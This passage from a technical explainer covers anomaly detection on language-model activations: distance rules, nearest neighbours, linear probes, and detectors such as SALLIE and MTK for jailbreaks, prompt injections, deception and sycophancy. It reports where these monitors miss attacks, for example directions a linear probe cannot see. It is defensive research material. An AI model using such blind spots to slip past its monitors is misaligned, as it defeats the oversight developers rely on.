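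How much it helps depends on how the network was trained. The table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues' experiments. In the two BERT rows, the task was to detect requests outside a virtual assistant's scope.

| Network | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image network trained on CIFAR-100 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Network trained on bacterial DNA | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| BERT, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
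| BERT, fine-tuned on the assistant's requests | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| Pretrained image transformer, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.944 | 0.931 |

After fine-tuning on labelled groups, the plain distance usually did as well as the relative distance or slightly better, except on DNA data, where the relative distance still did much better. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes features that do not help tell the groups apart, which leaves less noise to subtract. The pretrained-only row is the closer comparison for a general-purpose language model, because such a model has not been trained on the engineer's particular groups.

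In the DNA experiments, the plain distance became worse at detecting anomalies as the network became more accurate. Its AUROC was 0.662 early on, when the network classified 82% of test sequences correctly, but fell to 0.531 once accuracy reached 86%. The relative distance improved along with the network and then levelled off. A developer who fits a profile to each new version of a model therefore cannot assume that a more accurate version will be easier to monitor.

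The relative distance has not solved the problem of detecting anomalies that resemble the normal images. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) again found the plain distance weak on these anomalies. Its method, which adjusts the covariance, improved both the plain and relative distances.

### A filter for strange requests

The relative distance needs groups. With only one, $M_c$ and $M_0$ are identical and every input scores zero. A chatbot's ordinary requests have no natural set of classes, so *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced the background with a cruder description of the same data:

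$$(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)\;-\;(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Here $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ keeps the variance of each coordinate and sets all the correlations to zero. The paper calls this the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance.

In the correlated example from earlier, the point (1, −1) breaks the usual pattern. Its full squared distance is 20 and its diagonal one is 2, so it scores 18. The point (3, 3) is more extreme but follows the pattern. Its full squared distance is 9.5 and its diagonal one is 18, so it scores −8.5, lower than the centre. Unusual combinations of values therefore raise the score, while large values that follow the pattern lower it. This should help if harmless requests vary mostly in size along familiar directions, but the score could miss an anomaly that is extreme in a familiar direction.

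Anthropic fitted the mean and covariance to activations on prompts from its helpfulness data, in which people asked for ordinary assistance. The fit used no harmful prompts. Anthropic then tested whether the score could pick out prompts from its harmlessness data, in which people had tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. Larger models gave better results, and in the large models the middle layers worked best. The highest AUROC was about 0.85, from the middle layers of a model with 52 billion parameters.

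Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. The smallest model, with 13 million parameters, reached 0.86 with ten examples. Ten labels therefore improved detection about as much as making the model 4,000 times larger. Even a handful of known anomalies is a strong reason to move away from a pure distance rule, at least if future anomalies will be of the same kind.

The pure rule has the advantage of not depending on any particular kind of harm. Anthropic suggests using it for systems that should answer only a narrow range of requests, such as coding assistants. The 0.85 may slightly overstate performance at detecting harm, because the helpful and harmful prompts were collected separately and could differ in style as well as intent.

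### Distance to the nearest stored examples

The single-centre and several-centre rules both assume that normal activations form roughly elliptical clouds. If the activations lie along a curve or in many small, unlabelled clumps, their mean may be far from all of them. An alternative is to keep the normal examples and measure how far a new activation is from the closest ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applied this idea to image classifiers. Salehi and colleagues explain that the motive was doubt about whether the Mahalanobis rule's distributional assumptions always hold.

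1. Record an activation for each normal example, divide it by its own length, and store the result.
2. Record the activation for the new input and divide it by its length.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new activation to every stored one, and sort the distances from smallest to largest.
4. Use the $k$-th distance in the list as the anomaly score.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes how to set a threshold from the stored examples. The method computes the distance from each example to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour and sorts these $n$ distances in ascending order. To flag a share $\alpha$ of normal inputs, it uses the distance at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 1,000 examples and a target of 1%, that is the 990th distance. An implementation has to exclude each example from its own list of neighbours, or the thresholds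 will be too low.

Dividing each activation by its length leaves only its direction. The squared distance between two unit vectors is $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so ranking neighbours by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity. In a language model, a few coordinates with very large values can make all the activations point in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the mean and scaling each coordinate before dividing by length avoids this.

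A larger $k$ gives some protection against contamination of the stored set. If the set contains one anomaly, a second anomaly of the same kind will lie right beside it and score near zero with $k=1$. With $k=10$, the set would have to contain ten such anomalies for the next one to score near zero. However, a legitimate kind of input with fewer than ten stored examples will also look anomalous.

The search also takes time. Comparing an activation with $n$ stored examples in $d$ dimensions takes about $nd$ multiplications, while a Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix takes about $d^2$. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, the two take about the same number of multiplications with 4,096 stored examples. With a million examples, an exact search takes roughly 250 times as many as the Mahalanobis distance.

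### Comparing local densities

Nearest-neighbour distance is less reliable when some kinds of normal input vary much more than others. A customer-service model might receive thousands of nearly identical questions about passwords and much more varied complaints. The complaints lie far from one another, so an ordinary complaint can score higher than a strange message that lies close to the password questions.

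The local outlier factor compares the density of examples around an input with the density around its neighbours. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced it in *LOF* in 2000, arguing that it is often better to measure how much of an outlier something is than to classify it as an outlier or not. For stored examples $o$ and a new activation $h$, the calculation is as follows.

1. For each stored example, find $r_k(o)$, the distance to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour.
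2. Find the $k$ stored examples nearest to $h$.
3. For each of them, compute the reachability distance, $\max\{r_k(o),\lVert h-o\rVert\}$. Using $r_k(o)$ as a minimum stops tiny gaps between points from causing wild scores.
4. Average these distances and take the reciprocal. This is the local density at $h$.
5. Compute the local density at each of the $k$ neighbours in the same way.
6. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density at $h$.

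A result near 1 means the activation is about as crowded as its neighbours, while a result well above 1 means it is much less crowded than they are.

In a one-dimensional example with $k=2$, the password questions lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the complaints lie at 10, 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30. A strange message lies at 1.5, and a new, ordinary complaint lies at 20.

| New input | Distance to second-nearest neighbour | Local outlier factor |
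|---|---|---|
| Strange message at 1.5 | 1.1 | 7 |
| Ordinary complaint at 20 | 2 | 1 |

The distance to the second neighbour ranks the ordinary complaint as more anomalous than the strange message. The local outlier factor correctly reverses this order, because the strange message has an average reachability distance of 1.05 in a neighbourhood where 0.15 is typical.

Because of this sensitivity, a harmless change in wording could produce a large factor in a very tight cluster, even though the activation has hardly moved. The engineer also has to choose $k$, and if it is too small, a few repeated anomalies can form a dense neighbourhood of their own.

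### Two detectors that compare prompts with stored examples

Two detectors from 2026 apply nearest neighbours to a language model's activation at the last prompt token. Both store malicious examples as well as harmless ones, so they use more information than a rule that measures only distance from normal examples.

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) presents a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections in models that accept both text and images. The detector stores activations from about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs. At each layer, it uses cosine similarity to find the 3 to 11 stored activations, depending on the setting, that are closest to the new input's activation. The layer's score is the share of these neighbours that came from malicious inputs. The detector averages the scores over a range of layers and compares the average with a threshold before the model generates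 any text.

SALLIE's score is therefore a vote among an input's nearest neighbours rather than a measure of distance. An input far from everything in the store still passes if its nearest neighbours are harmless.

Azov and colleagues tested three small open models, using validation data to choose the layers and thresholds so that at most 0.1% of harmless inputs would raise an alarm. The F1 score in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 2C / (2C + F + M), where C is the number of attacks caught, F is the number of false alarms and M is the number of missed attacks.

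| | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-3 | SmolVLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Text jailbreaks missed | 39% | 20% | 30% |
| Text injections missed | 32% | 25% | 76% |
| Image jailbreaks missed | 0% | 24% | 100% |
| Image injections missed | 0% | 32% | 59% |
| Harmless text flagged | 0.5% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Harmless images flagged | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The same design performed very differently across models. On Phi-3.5, the detector caught all 646 image attacks but flagged one harmless image in nine. On Gemma-3, its false-positive rate on text was about 60 times the limit used in validation. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 score of 0.93 when asked directly whether each input was malicious, though this requires a call to a second model.

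With Gemma-3, SALLIE caught 99% of the image injections in one benchmark but none of the 140 in another, called ASTRA, a failure that the average results don't show. When SALLIE averaged the activations over all input tokens instead of using only the last token's, it caught 76% of the ASTRA attacks. But on text, that change made it flag more than 80% of harmless inputs on both models where Azov and colleagues tried it.

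Some of the settings carried over to Gemma-4-E2B, a model that Azov and colleagues had not used to choose them. They kept the number of neighbours and the relative range of layers, built a new store of activations, and recalibrated only the threshold. With the new threshold, the F1 score on text was 0.79 instead of 0.62, and the score on images was 0.98 instead of 0.68.

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) uses far fewer examples and tracks how a prompt's neighbours change from layer to layer. A jailbreak is a harmful request wrapped in text designed to get it answered. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks tend to sit near malicious requests at some layers and near harmless ones at others, whereas harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts throughout.

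The detector keeps 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless ones. This average is 5.5 if the ten closest prompts are all harmless, and 25.5 if the 20 closest are malicious and the next ten are harmless. Using ranks instead of distances makes the layers comparable, even when activations are much larger at some layers than at others.

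Each prompt thus becomes a short list with one average rank per layer. MTK scores this list with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values. An unusual list tends to end up alone after only a few splits. Zhang and colleagues trained the forest only on lists from harmless prompts and used no jailbreaks at any stage.

MTK's average AUROC was 0.940 across ten kinds of jailbreak and four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It had the best result of the eight detectors compared in 31 of the 40 combinations of attack and model. Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of one type of jailbreak while flagging 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones. SelfDefend, which has a second language model judge the prompt, caught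 99% but flagged 55% of the dangerous-sounding prompts.

The choice of stored examples probably accounts for part of this. A quarter of MTK's stored harmless prompts sound dangerous, and they come from the same benchmark as the dangerous-sounding harmless prompts in the test. When Zhang and colleagues added such prompts to the other detectors' training data, false alarms mostly fell, but the detectors often caught fewer jailbreaks. Similarly, about a third of the stored malicious prompts came from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, and all the test jailbreaks were built from AdvBench requests. Zhang and colleagues report that MTK remained robust when they varied the source and size of the stored set.

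## Scoring along a learned direction: linear discriminants and probes

SALLIE and MTK compare each new activation with thousands of stored examples, some harmless and some malicious. An engineer who has labelled examples of both kinds can instead store one direction and score each activation by its projection onto that direction, which takes much less memory and computation. If the two groups share a covariance, choosing the nearer centre by Mahalanobis distance is equivalent to using a linear rule of this kind.

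### From two distances to one direction

Let $\mu_0$ be the centre of the normal examples, $\mu_1$ the centre of the anomalous ones, and $\Sigma$ their shared covariance. A natural anomaly score is the squared distance to the normal centre minus the squared distance to the anomalous one:

$$(h-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_0)-(h-\mu_1)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_1).$$

The quadratic term $h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h$ cancels, as it did when Lee and colleagues compared classes, and the rest simplifies to

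$$2\,w^{\top}\!\left(h-\frac{\mu_0+\mu_1}{2}\right),\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The score is therefore linear in the activation. It is zero halfway between the centres and positive for activations closer to the anomalous centre. This rule is called linear discriminant analysis (LDA).

According to scikit-learn's guide *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, LDA assigns a point to the group whose centre is nearest in Mahalanobis distance, with an adjustment for how common each group is. If both groups are Gaussian and one input in 1,000 is anomalous, half the score above must exceed $\ln 999\approx 6.9$ before an input is more likely to be anomalous than normal. The adjustment changes the threshold but not the ranking of inputs, so it doesn't affect the AUROC.

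If the groups have different covariances, the quadratic terms do not cancel and the boundary is curved. The resulting rule, quadratic discriminant analysis, needs a separate covariance matrix for the anomalies, and few engineers have enough anomalies to estimate one.

### Fisher's criterion

Fisher arrived at the same direction without assuming that the groups are Gaussian. He looked for the direction along which the centres lie furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. With $\Delta=\mu_1-\mu_0$, this means maximising

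$$J(w)=\frac{(w^{\top}\Delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma w}.$$

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) gives the criterion in its traditional form, with sums of squared deviations in the denominator instead of a covariance. This rescales $J$ but does not change the best direction.

To find the maximum, substitute $u=\Sigma^{1/2}w$, which gives

$$J=\frac{(u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta)^2}{u^{\top}u}.$$

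This is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta$, so the best $w$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the LDA direction. The maximum is $\Delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the squared Mahalanobis distance between the two centres.

The square root of $J$ is the gap between the groups in standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian, the AUROC is $\Phi(\sqrt{J/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

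For example, take the normal activations from the earlier illustration, centred at (0, 0) with variances of 9 and 0.25. Suppose the anomalies have the same spread but are centred at (3, 1).

| Direction | Gap between centres | Standard deviation | Separation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate only, (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| Difference of means, (3, 1) | 10 | 9.0 | 1.1 | 0.78 |
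| Second coordinate only, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| LDA, (1/3, 4) | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.94 |

The difference of means gives the first coordinate three times the weight of the second, because the centres are three times as far apart in the first. But the groups also overlap heavily in the first coordinate, so the difference of means does worse than a rule that ignores it. LDA divides the difference in each coordinate by the variance in that coordinate, which gives the second coordinate 12 times the weight of the first.

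The two directions can also classify the same activation differently. With the threshold halfway between the centres, the difference of means flags (3, 0) and passes (0, 1.5). LDA passes (3, 0) and flags (0, 1.5), which agrees with their Mahalanobis distances from the normal centre, 1 and 3 respectively.

### Three ways to fit the direction

The difference of means takes the least computation and is the easiest direction to update, because it requires only two averages. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that it coincides with the LDA direction when the groups have equal, spherical covariances, meaning the same spread in every direction. Language model activations are far from spherical, so the difference of means is usually somewhat less accurate than LDA.

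In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) call a classifier built on this direction a mass-mean probe. They also define a version that multiplies the direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is LDA. This is equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking the difference of means. In the example, whitening divides the coordinates by 3 and 0.5, so the gap between the centres becomes (1, 2), and its length of 2.2 is the separation that LDA achieves.

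LDA takes more computation because it also needs the full covariance matrix. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to add a small constant to its diagonal.

Logistic regression fits the boundary without first describing the groups. It models the probability that an activation is anomalous as

$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^{\top}h+b)}}$$

and adjusts $w$ and $b$ step by step to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It assumes that the log-odds are linear in the activation, which can hold even when the groups aren't Gaussian. If they are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the LDA direction, given unlimited data.

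With limited data, a logistic regression probe needs a penalty on large weights, usually $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. When a layer has more dimensions than there are training examples, some direction almost always separates the examples perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. A very large $\lambda$ turns the learned direction towards the difference of means, while a very small one, on separable data, turns it towards the direction that gives the widest margin between the groups.

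### When the fits disagree

Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression can miss the direction a model uses to represent a concept. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and topic, which varies independently of truth, along another that is not perpendicular to it. On separable data, logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to reduce interference from topic. The difference between the mean activations of true and false statements still points along truth, because topic has the same average in both groups and cancels.

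Their evidence comes from steering, or adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They fitted directions on statements about cities and used them to make LLaMA-2 models treat false Spanish translations as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference of means produced 77% of the full effect and logistic regression produced 13%. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58% and 55%, so the difference of means had almost no advantage on this test.

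The argument matters less for detection, because a detector only has to rank inputs correctly. The same kind of tilt makes LDA's direction the best one in the worked example. Marks and Tegmark themselves include the covariance correction when they test a mass-mean probe on the dataset it came from, and leave it out on other datasets.

The correction may work less well on other datasets because it relies on the spread staying the same. If the variance of the second coordinate in the example rises from 0.25 to 9, the AUROC of the LDA direction falls from 0.94 to 0.62. The AUROC of the difference of means, which gave that coordinate little weight, falls only from 0.78 to 0.77.

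Two experiments that compared all three fits are consistent with this. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain prose. They used probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow, and scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes.

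Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on data unlike their training data. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt named "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it named "Bob". They trained probes to recognise correct answers on Alice's easy questions, then tested them on Bob's hard ones. In the table, a score of 0 means a probe did no better than one trained on Bob's faulty labels, and a score of 1 means it matched one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts.

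| Fit | Balp-Straffon and colleagues, familiar data | Mallen and colleagues, unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| LDA | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.68 |

LDA came first on familiar data and last on unfamiliar data. The two columns use different tasks, models and measures, so only the order within each column is meaningful. LDA may also have done poorly in the second column simply because Mallen and colleagues had at most 4,000 training examples per dataset, too few to estimate a covariance well in layers with thousands of dimensions.

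On the familiar data, a baseline classifier reached 0.80 when given only which instructions conflicted, how they were worded and which one was in the system prompt. The difference of means barely improved on this baseline, while LDA improved on it by 17 percentage points.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also measured the absolute cosine similarity between the directions, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaged over layers, it was 0.02 between the difference of means and LDA, and 0.30 between LDA and logistic regression. But cosine similarity is a poor guide to how similarly two probes rank inputs, because it doesn't depend on how the activations are spread. Two nearly perpendicular directions can still give highly correlated scores if the activations vary together along both.

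Separating the groups well did not make a direction good for steering either. Adding the LDA direction raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt from 13% to only 16%. Adding the average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each type of conflict, raised it to 53%. An engineer should therefore choose a detector by its detection performance, regardless of how well its direction steers the model.

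Neither logistic regression nor the difference of means alone has consistently performed better in comparisons. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) found logistic regression more accurate on held-out examples from the same dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports mixed results on unfamiliar data. For conversations with serious real-world consequences, the best logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774 and the best difference of means 0.737. For sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, the difference of means had the highest AUROC, 0.879.

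### Contrast pairs

An engineer who has never recorded a real anomaly can sometimes construct training examples as contrast pairs. Each pair consists of two inputs that are as alike as possible except in the property the probe should detect. The engineer records an activation for each input, labels one normal and the other anomalous, and fits a probe to many such pairs.

The deception pairs in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* follow a design from earlier research. In each pair, one system prompt describes an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. After both, a user asks for a fact and the assistant begins the same true statement, cut off five words before the end. The probe uses only the activations on this unfinished statement. If it also used those on the system prompt, it could separate the two cases by detecting the word "deceptive".

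Each sycophancy pair has one user message containing a false claim and two replies, one that accepts the claim and one that corrects it. A probe trained only on these pairs could learn to detect agreement rather than sycophancy, so 29% of the normal set consists of replies that agree with a user who is right. The paper did not separately measure how well its probes distinguished sycophantic from honest agreement, so they may still rely partly on how closely the reply resembles the user's claim.

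Pairing makes the difference of means more precise. If $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the two activations in pair $i$, then

$$\mu_1-\mu_0=\frac1n\sum_i\left(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\right),$$

and whatever the members of a pair share cancels out. Suppose each activation has variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction and the correlation within pairs is $\rho$. The error in the estimated difference then has variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/n$, compared with $2\sigma^2/n$ for unrelated examples. With a correlation of 0.9, 100 pairs give the same precision as 1,000 unrelated examples of each kind.

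A new input has no partner, however, so its subject matter still affects its score. The covariance in LDA should therefore come from each activation's deviation from its group centre. The differences within pairs vary much less and would understate how much new inputs vary.

Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem by appending each of the two possible answers to every question and recording an activation for both versions. Logistic regression on the combined activations scored 0.75 on Bob's hard questions, up from 0.68. The method requires a question with two known answers and extra computation for each input.

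Even carefully matched pairs can give a probe the wrong direction. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), the average differences for six supposedly separate properties were dominated by a shared signal that the prompt had been modified. An anomaly detector built on such a difference might flag any edited prompt. Trained probes for the six properties, however, pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in Qwen3-235B.

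One remedy is to include training examples in which the unwanted signal predicts the wrong label. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about cities, the model usually assigned higher probability to the true ones, with a correlation of 0.85. Adding "not" to the statements changed the correlation to −0.63. Probes trained on both kinds of statement generalised better than probes trained only on the originals. Similarly, adding harmlessly edited prompts to the normal set would stop edits from being a reliable sign of an anomaly.

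Matching cannot guarantee that a staged anomaly resembles a real one. Researchers have tested whether it does on models trained to deceive or defect, but a developer worried about an unknown failure has no equivalent model to test on.

### Training on a handful of anomalies

After a real failure, a developer may have a few confirmed anomalies and an almost unlimited supply of normal examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studies whether to train a probe on all those normal examples or only as many as there are anomalies.

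Tyagi and Heimersheim ran two main tests. In one, probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9b had to detect spam emails, with 1,750 normal emails available for training. In the other, probes on layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B had to detect dishonest answers, with 340 normal examples. The dishonest answers came from a benchmark that establishes what the model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They kept only examples where the model evidently knew the right answer, so that the probes would have to detect dishonesty rather than ignorance.

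Their linear probe was a logistic regression with a squared penalty and equal total weight for both groups. With 5 spam emails and 1,750 normal ones, each spam email counts 350 times as much as each normal one. They also tested other designs, including attention pooling. Each result is an average over ten random selections of the data.

The table shows the average change in performance across the five best probes when they were trained on all the normal examples instead of a balanced set. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

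| Test | Anomalies in training | AUROC | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 |

The extra normal examples helped most when anomalies were scarcest, partly because they reduced the error in the estimated difference of means. The variance of that error is proportional to $1/n_0+1/n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of normal and anomalous examples. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. Increasing the normal examples to 1,750 reduces it to just over 0.2, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.2. A probe can also use the extra examples to learn how normal activations vary and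 avoid noisy directions.

The benefit did not carry over reliably to text messages, where the probes caught fewer anomalies at the 1% false-positive rate. This may be because the extra emails adapted the probes more closely to emails.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the number of anomalies in this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the share of anomalies caught by 10.4 percentage points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number 10-fold or 20-fold reduced performance, especially when there were very few real examples. Some of the generated emails were almost the same, and the probes seem to have learned the generator's style.

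In a further test on Qwen3 models of different sizes, probes on the larger models usually needed fewer anomalies. This is encouraging, but spam is an easy concept for a language model, and each model was probed at only one layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test the difference of means or LDA. The closest evidence for a simpler detector is still Anthropic's test with ten harmful prompts.

### Anomalies that a linear probe misses

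A linear probe cannot detect a change $\delta$ for which $w^{\top}\delta=0$, because the score stays the same however large the change is. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, 4,095 independent directions have this property. In the worked example, the LDA direction (1/3, 4) gives an activation at (12, −1) a score of zero, the same as the normal centre. But the activation's Mahalanobis distance from that centre is 4.5, so a distance rule would probably flag it.

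A linear probe can also fail when the engineer has plenty of labelled anomalies. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem that if two groups have the same mean, the best linear predictor ignores the activation. In Ren and colleagues' simulation, the normal points (at −1 and 1) and the anomalies (at −3 and 3) both had a mean of zero, so no linear probe could have separated them.

A nonlinear transformation of the activations can make such anomalies detectable. Squaring the informative coordinate in that simulation gives the normal examples a mean of about 1 and the anomalies a mean of about 9, so a linear rule can separate them. When the right transformation is unknown, one option is to apply many random nonlinear functions and take the difference of means of the results, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* describes.

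Networks sometimes represent a combination of two features along its own direction, which a linear probe can find. von Rütte and colleagues trained probes to recognise appropriate behaviour, which they defined as complying with a harmless request or refusing a harmful one. If the activations contained only a harmfulness direction and a compliance direction, the appropriate and inappropriate examples would have the same mean, and a linear probe would fail. Logistic regression was about 90% accurate in the late layers of Llama-2-chat, which suggests that those layers represent the combination itself.

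## Testing whether activations form compact, separated groups

Distance rules and linear discriminants describe a group of activations by its centre and spread. This description is accurate only if the group has a simple shape, and it helps to catch anomalies only if the anomalies lie outside the group. An engineer can check the shape of the normal groups using only normal data, but needs some examples of anomalies to check where they lie.

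### What each rule assumes

The Mahalanobis rule with several centres makes three assumptions:

1. Each normal group $c$ is roughly Gaussian, with centre $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$.
2. All the groups have the same covariance, so $\Sigma_c=\Sigma$ for every $c$.
3. Anomalies fall outside every normal group, so their distance to the nearest centre is larger than it is for nearly all normal activations.

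Other rules need only some of these.

| Rule | Gaussian groups | Shared covariance | Anomalies outside every normal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one centre | Roughly | Not applicable | Yes |
| Mahalanobis distance, several centres | Roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | No | No, but similar density | Yes |
| LDA | Only to be the best possible rule | Yes, including the anomalies | No |
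| Logistic regression | No | No | No |

If a group has heavier tails than a Gaussian, a few ordinary inputs get very high anomaly scores. The engineer then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and moderate anomalies go undetected.

Unequal covariances make the detector too strict with some groups and too lenient with others. Suppose two normal groups of equal size have standard deviations of 1 and 3 along some direction. The shared variance is the average of 1 and 9, so the shared standard deviation is about 2.2. A threshold of 2 shared standard deviations flags about 14% of the wide group and fewer than 1 in 100,000 of the tight one. The detector misses an anomaly 4 units from the tight group's centre, because that distance is 4 of the group's own standard deviations but only 1.8 shared ones.

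If anomalies fall inside a normal group, no threshold on the distance will separate them from normal activations. A linear probe may still work, because it only needs the centres of the normal and anomalous activations to differ along some direction. For example, in a layer with 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, a shift of 2 standard deviations along one of them adds only 4 to a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,000, but a probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.92.

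### Two measures of separation

Take $N$ activations in groups of $n_c$ members, with an overall mean $\mu$. The variance within groups is

$$W=\frac1N\sum_c\sum_{i\in c}\lVert h_i-\mu_c\rVert^2,$$

and the variance between them is

$$B=\frac1N\sum_c n_c\lVert\mu_c-\mu\rVert^2.$$

They add up exactly to the total variance, the average squared distance of all the activations from $\mu$. One measure of separation is the ratio $B/W$. For two groups, another is the squared distance between their centres divided by the total variance:

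$$S=\frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert^2}{W+B}.$$

Johnston and colleagues compared $S$ with detection performance on "quirky" models, which follow a faulty rule when a cue appears in the prompt.

Suppose four normal activations lie at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and four anomalies lie at (6, 0), (8, 0), (6, 2) and (8, 2). The centres are (1, 1) and (7, 1), and the overall mean is (4, 1). The squared distance from each activation to its own centre is 2, so $W=2$. The squared distance from each centre to the overall mean is 9, so $B=9$. The ratio $B/W$ is 4.5, and $S$ is 36/11, or about 3.3.

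Both measures depend on the proportion of anomalies. If only 10% of the activations were anomalies and the groups kept the same centres and spread, $B/W$ would fall to 1.6 while $S$ would rise to 6.9. Comparisons between layers or models therefore need the same proportion of anomalies. When the groups are the same size, $S=4B/(W+B)$, so $S$ cannot exceed 4.

A probe can be accurate even when either measure is low, because both measures add up the variance in every direction, including directions unrelated to the anomaly. In the earlier worked example of LDA, with equal groups, LDA had an AUROC of 0.94 even though $B/W$ is only 0.27 and $S$ is 0.85. Whitening the activations first raises $S$ to 1.5, because it gives proper weight to the second coordinate.

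A high value can also be misleading if the engineer found the groups by clustering the activations. Splitting a single bell curve at its mean gives $B/W=1.75$ and $S=2.5$, although there is only one group. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, clustered average activations from language models and compared the result with random Gaussian points that had the same covariance. The separation in the real data was only 1.1 to 1.75 times as large. This comparison is strict because the covariance itself partly reflects real groups, but it is still a useful check on groups that come from clustering rather than labels.

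### Checking shape and spread

A quantile plot compares the activations with a Gaussian along one direction at a time.

1. Subtract from each activation the centre of its own group.
2. Project the results onto a direction and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Sort the values and plot them against the values that a standard Gaussian would give at the same ranks.

On a normal Q-Q plot, Gaussian data form a straight diagonal line, and heavy tails bend it at both ends. Of 10,000 Gaussian values, about 27 should lie more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, so a count in the hundreds is a clear sign of heavy tails. The directions tested should include several principal components, because a random direction mixes many coordinates, and such mixtures tend to look Gaussian even when the data are not.

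Vector lengths provide a check that does not depend on choosing a direction. If activations are Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, their squared length has

$$\text{mean } \operatorname{tr}\Sigma+\lVert\mu\rVert^2,\qquad \text{variance } \sum_j\left(2\lambda_j^2+4m_j^2\lambda_j\right),$$

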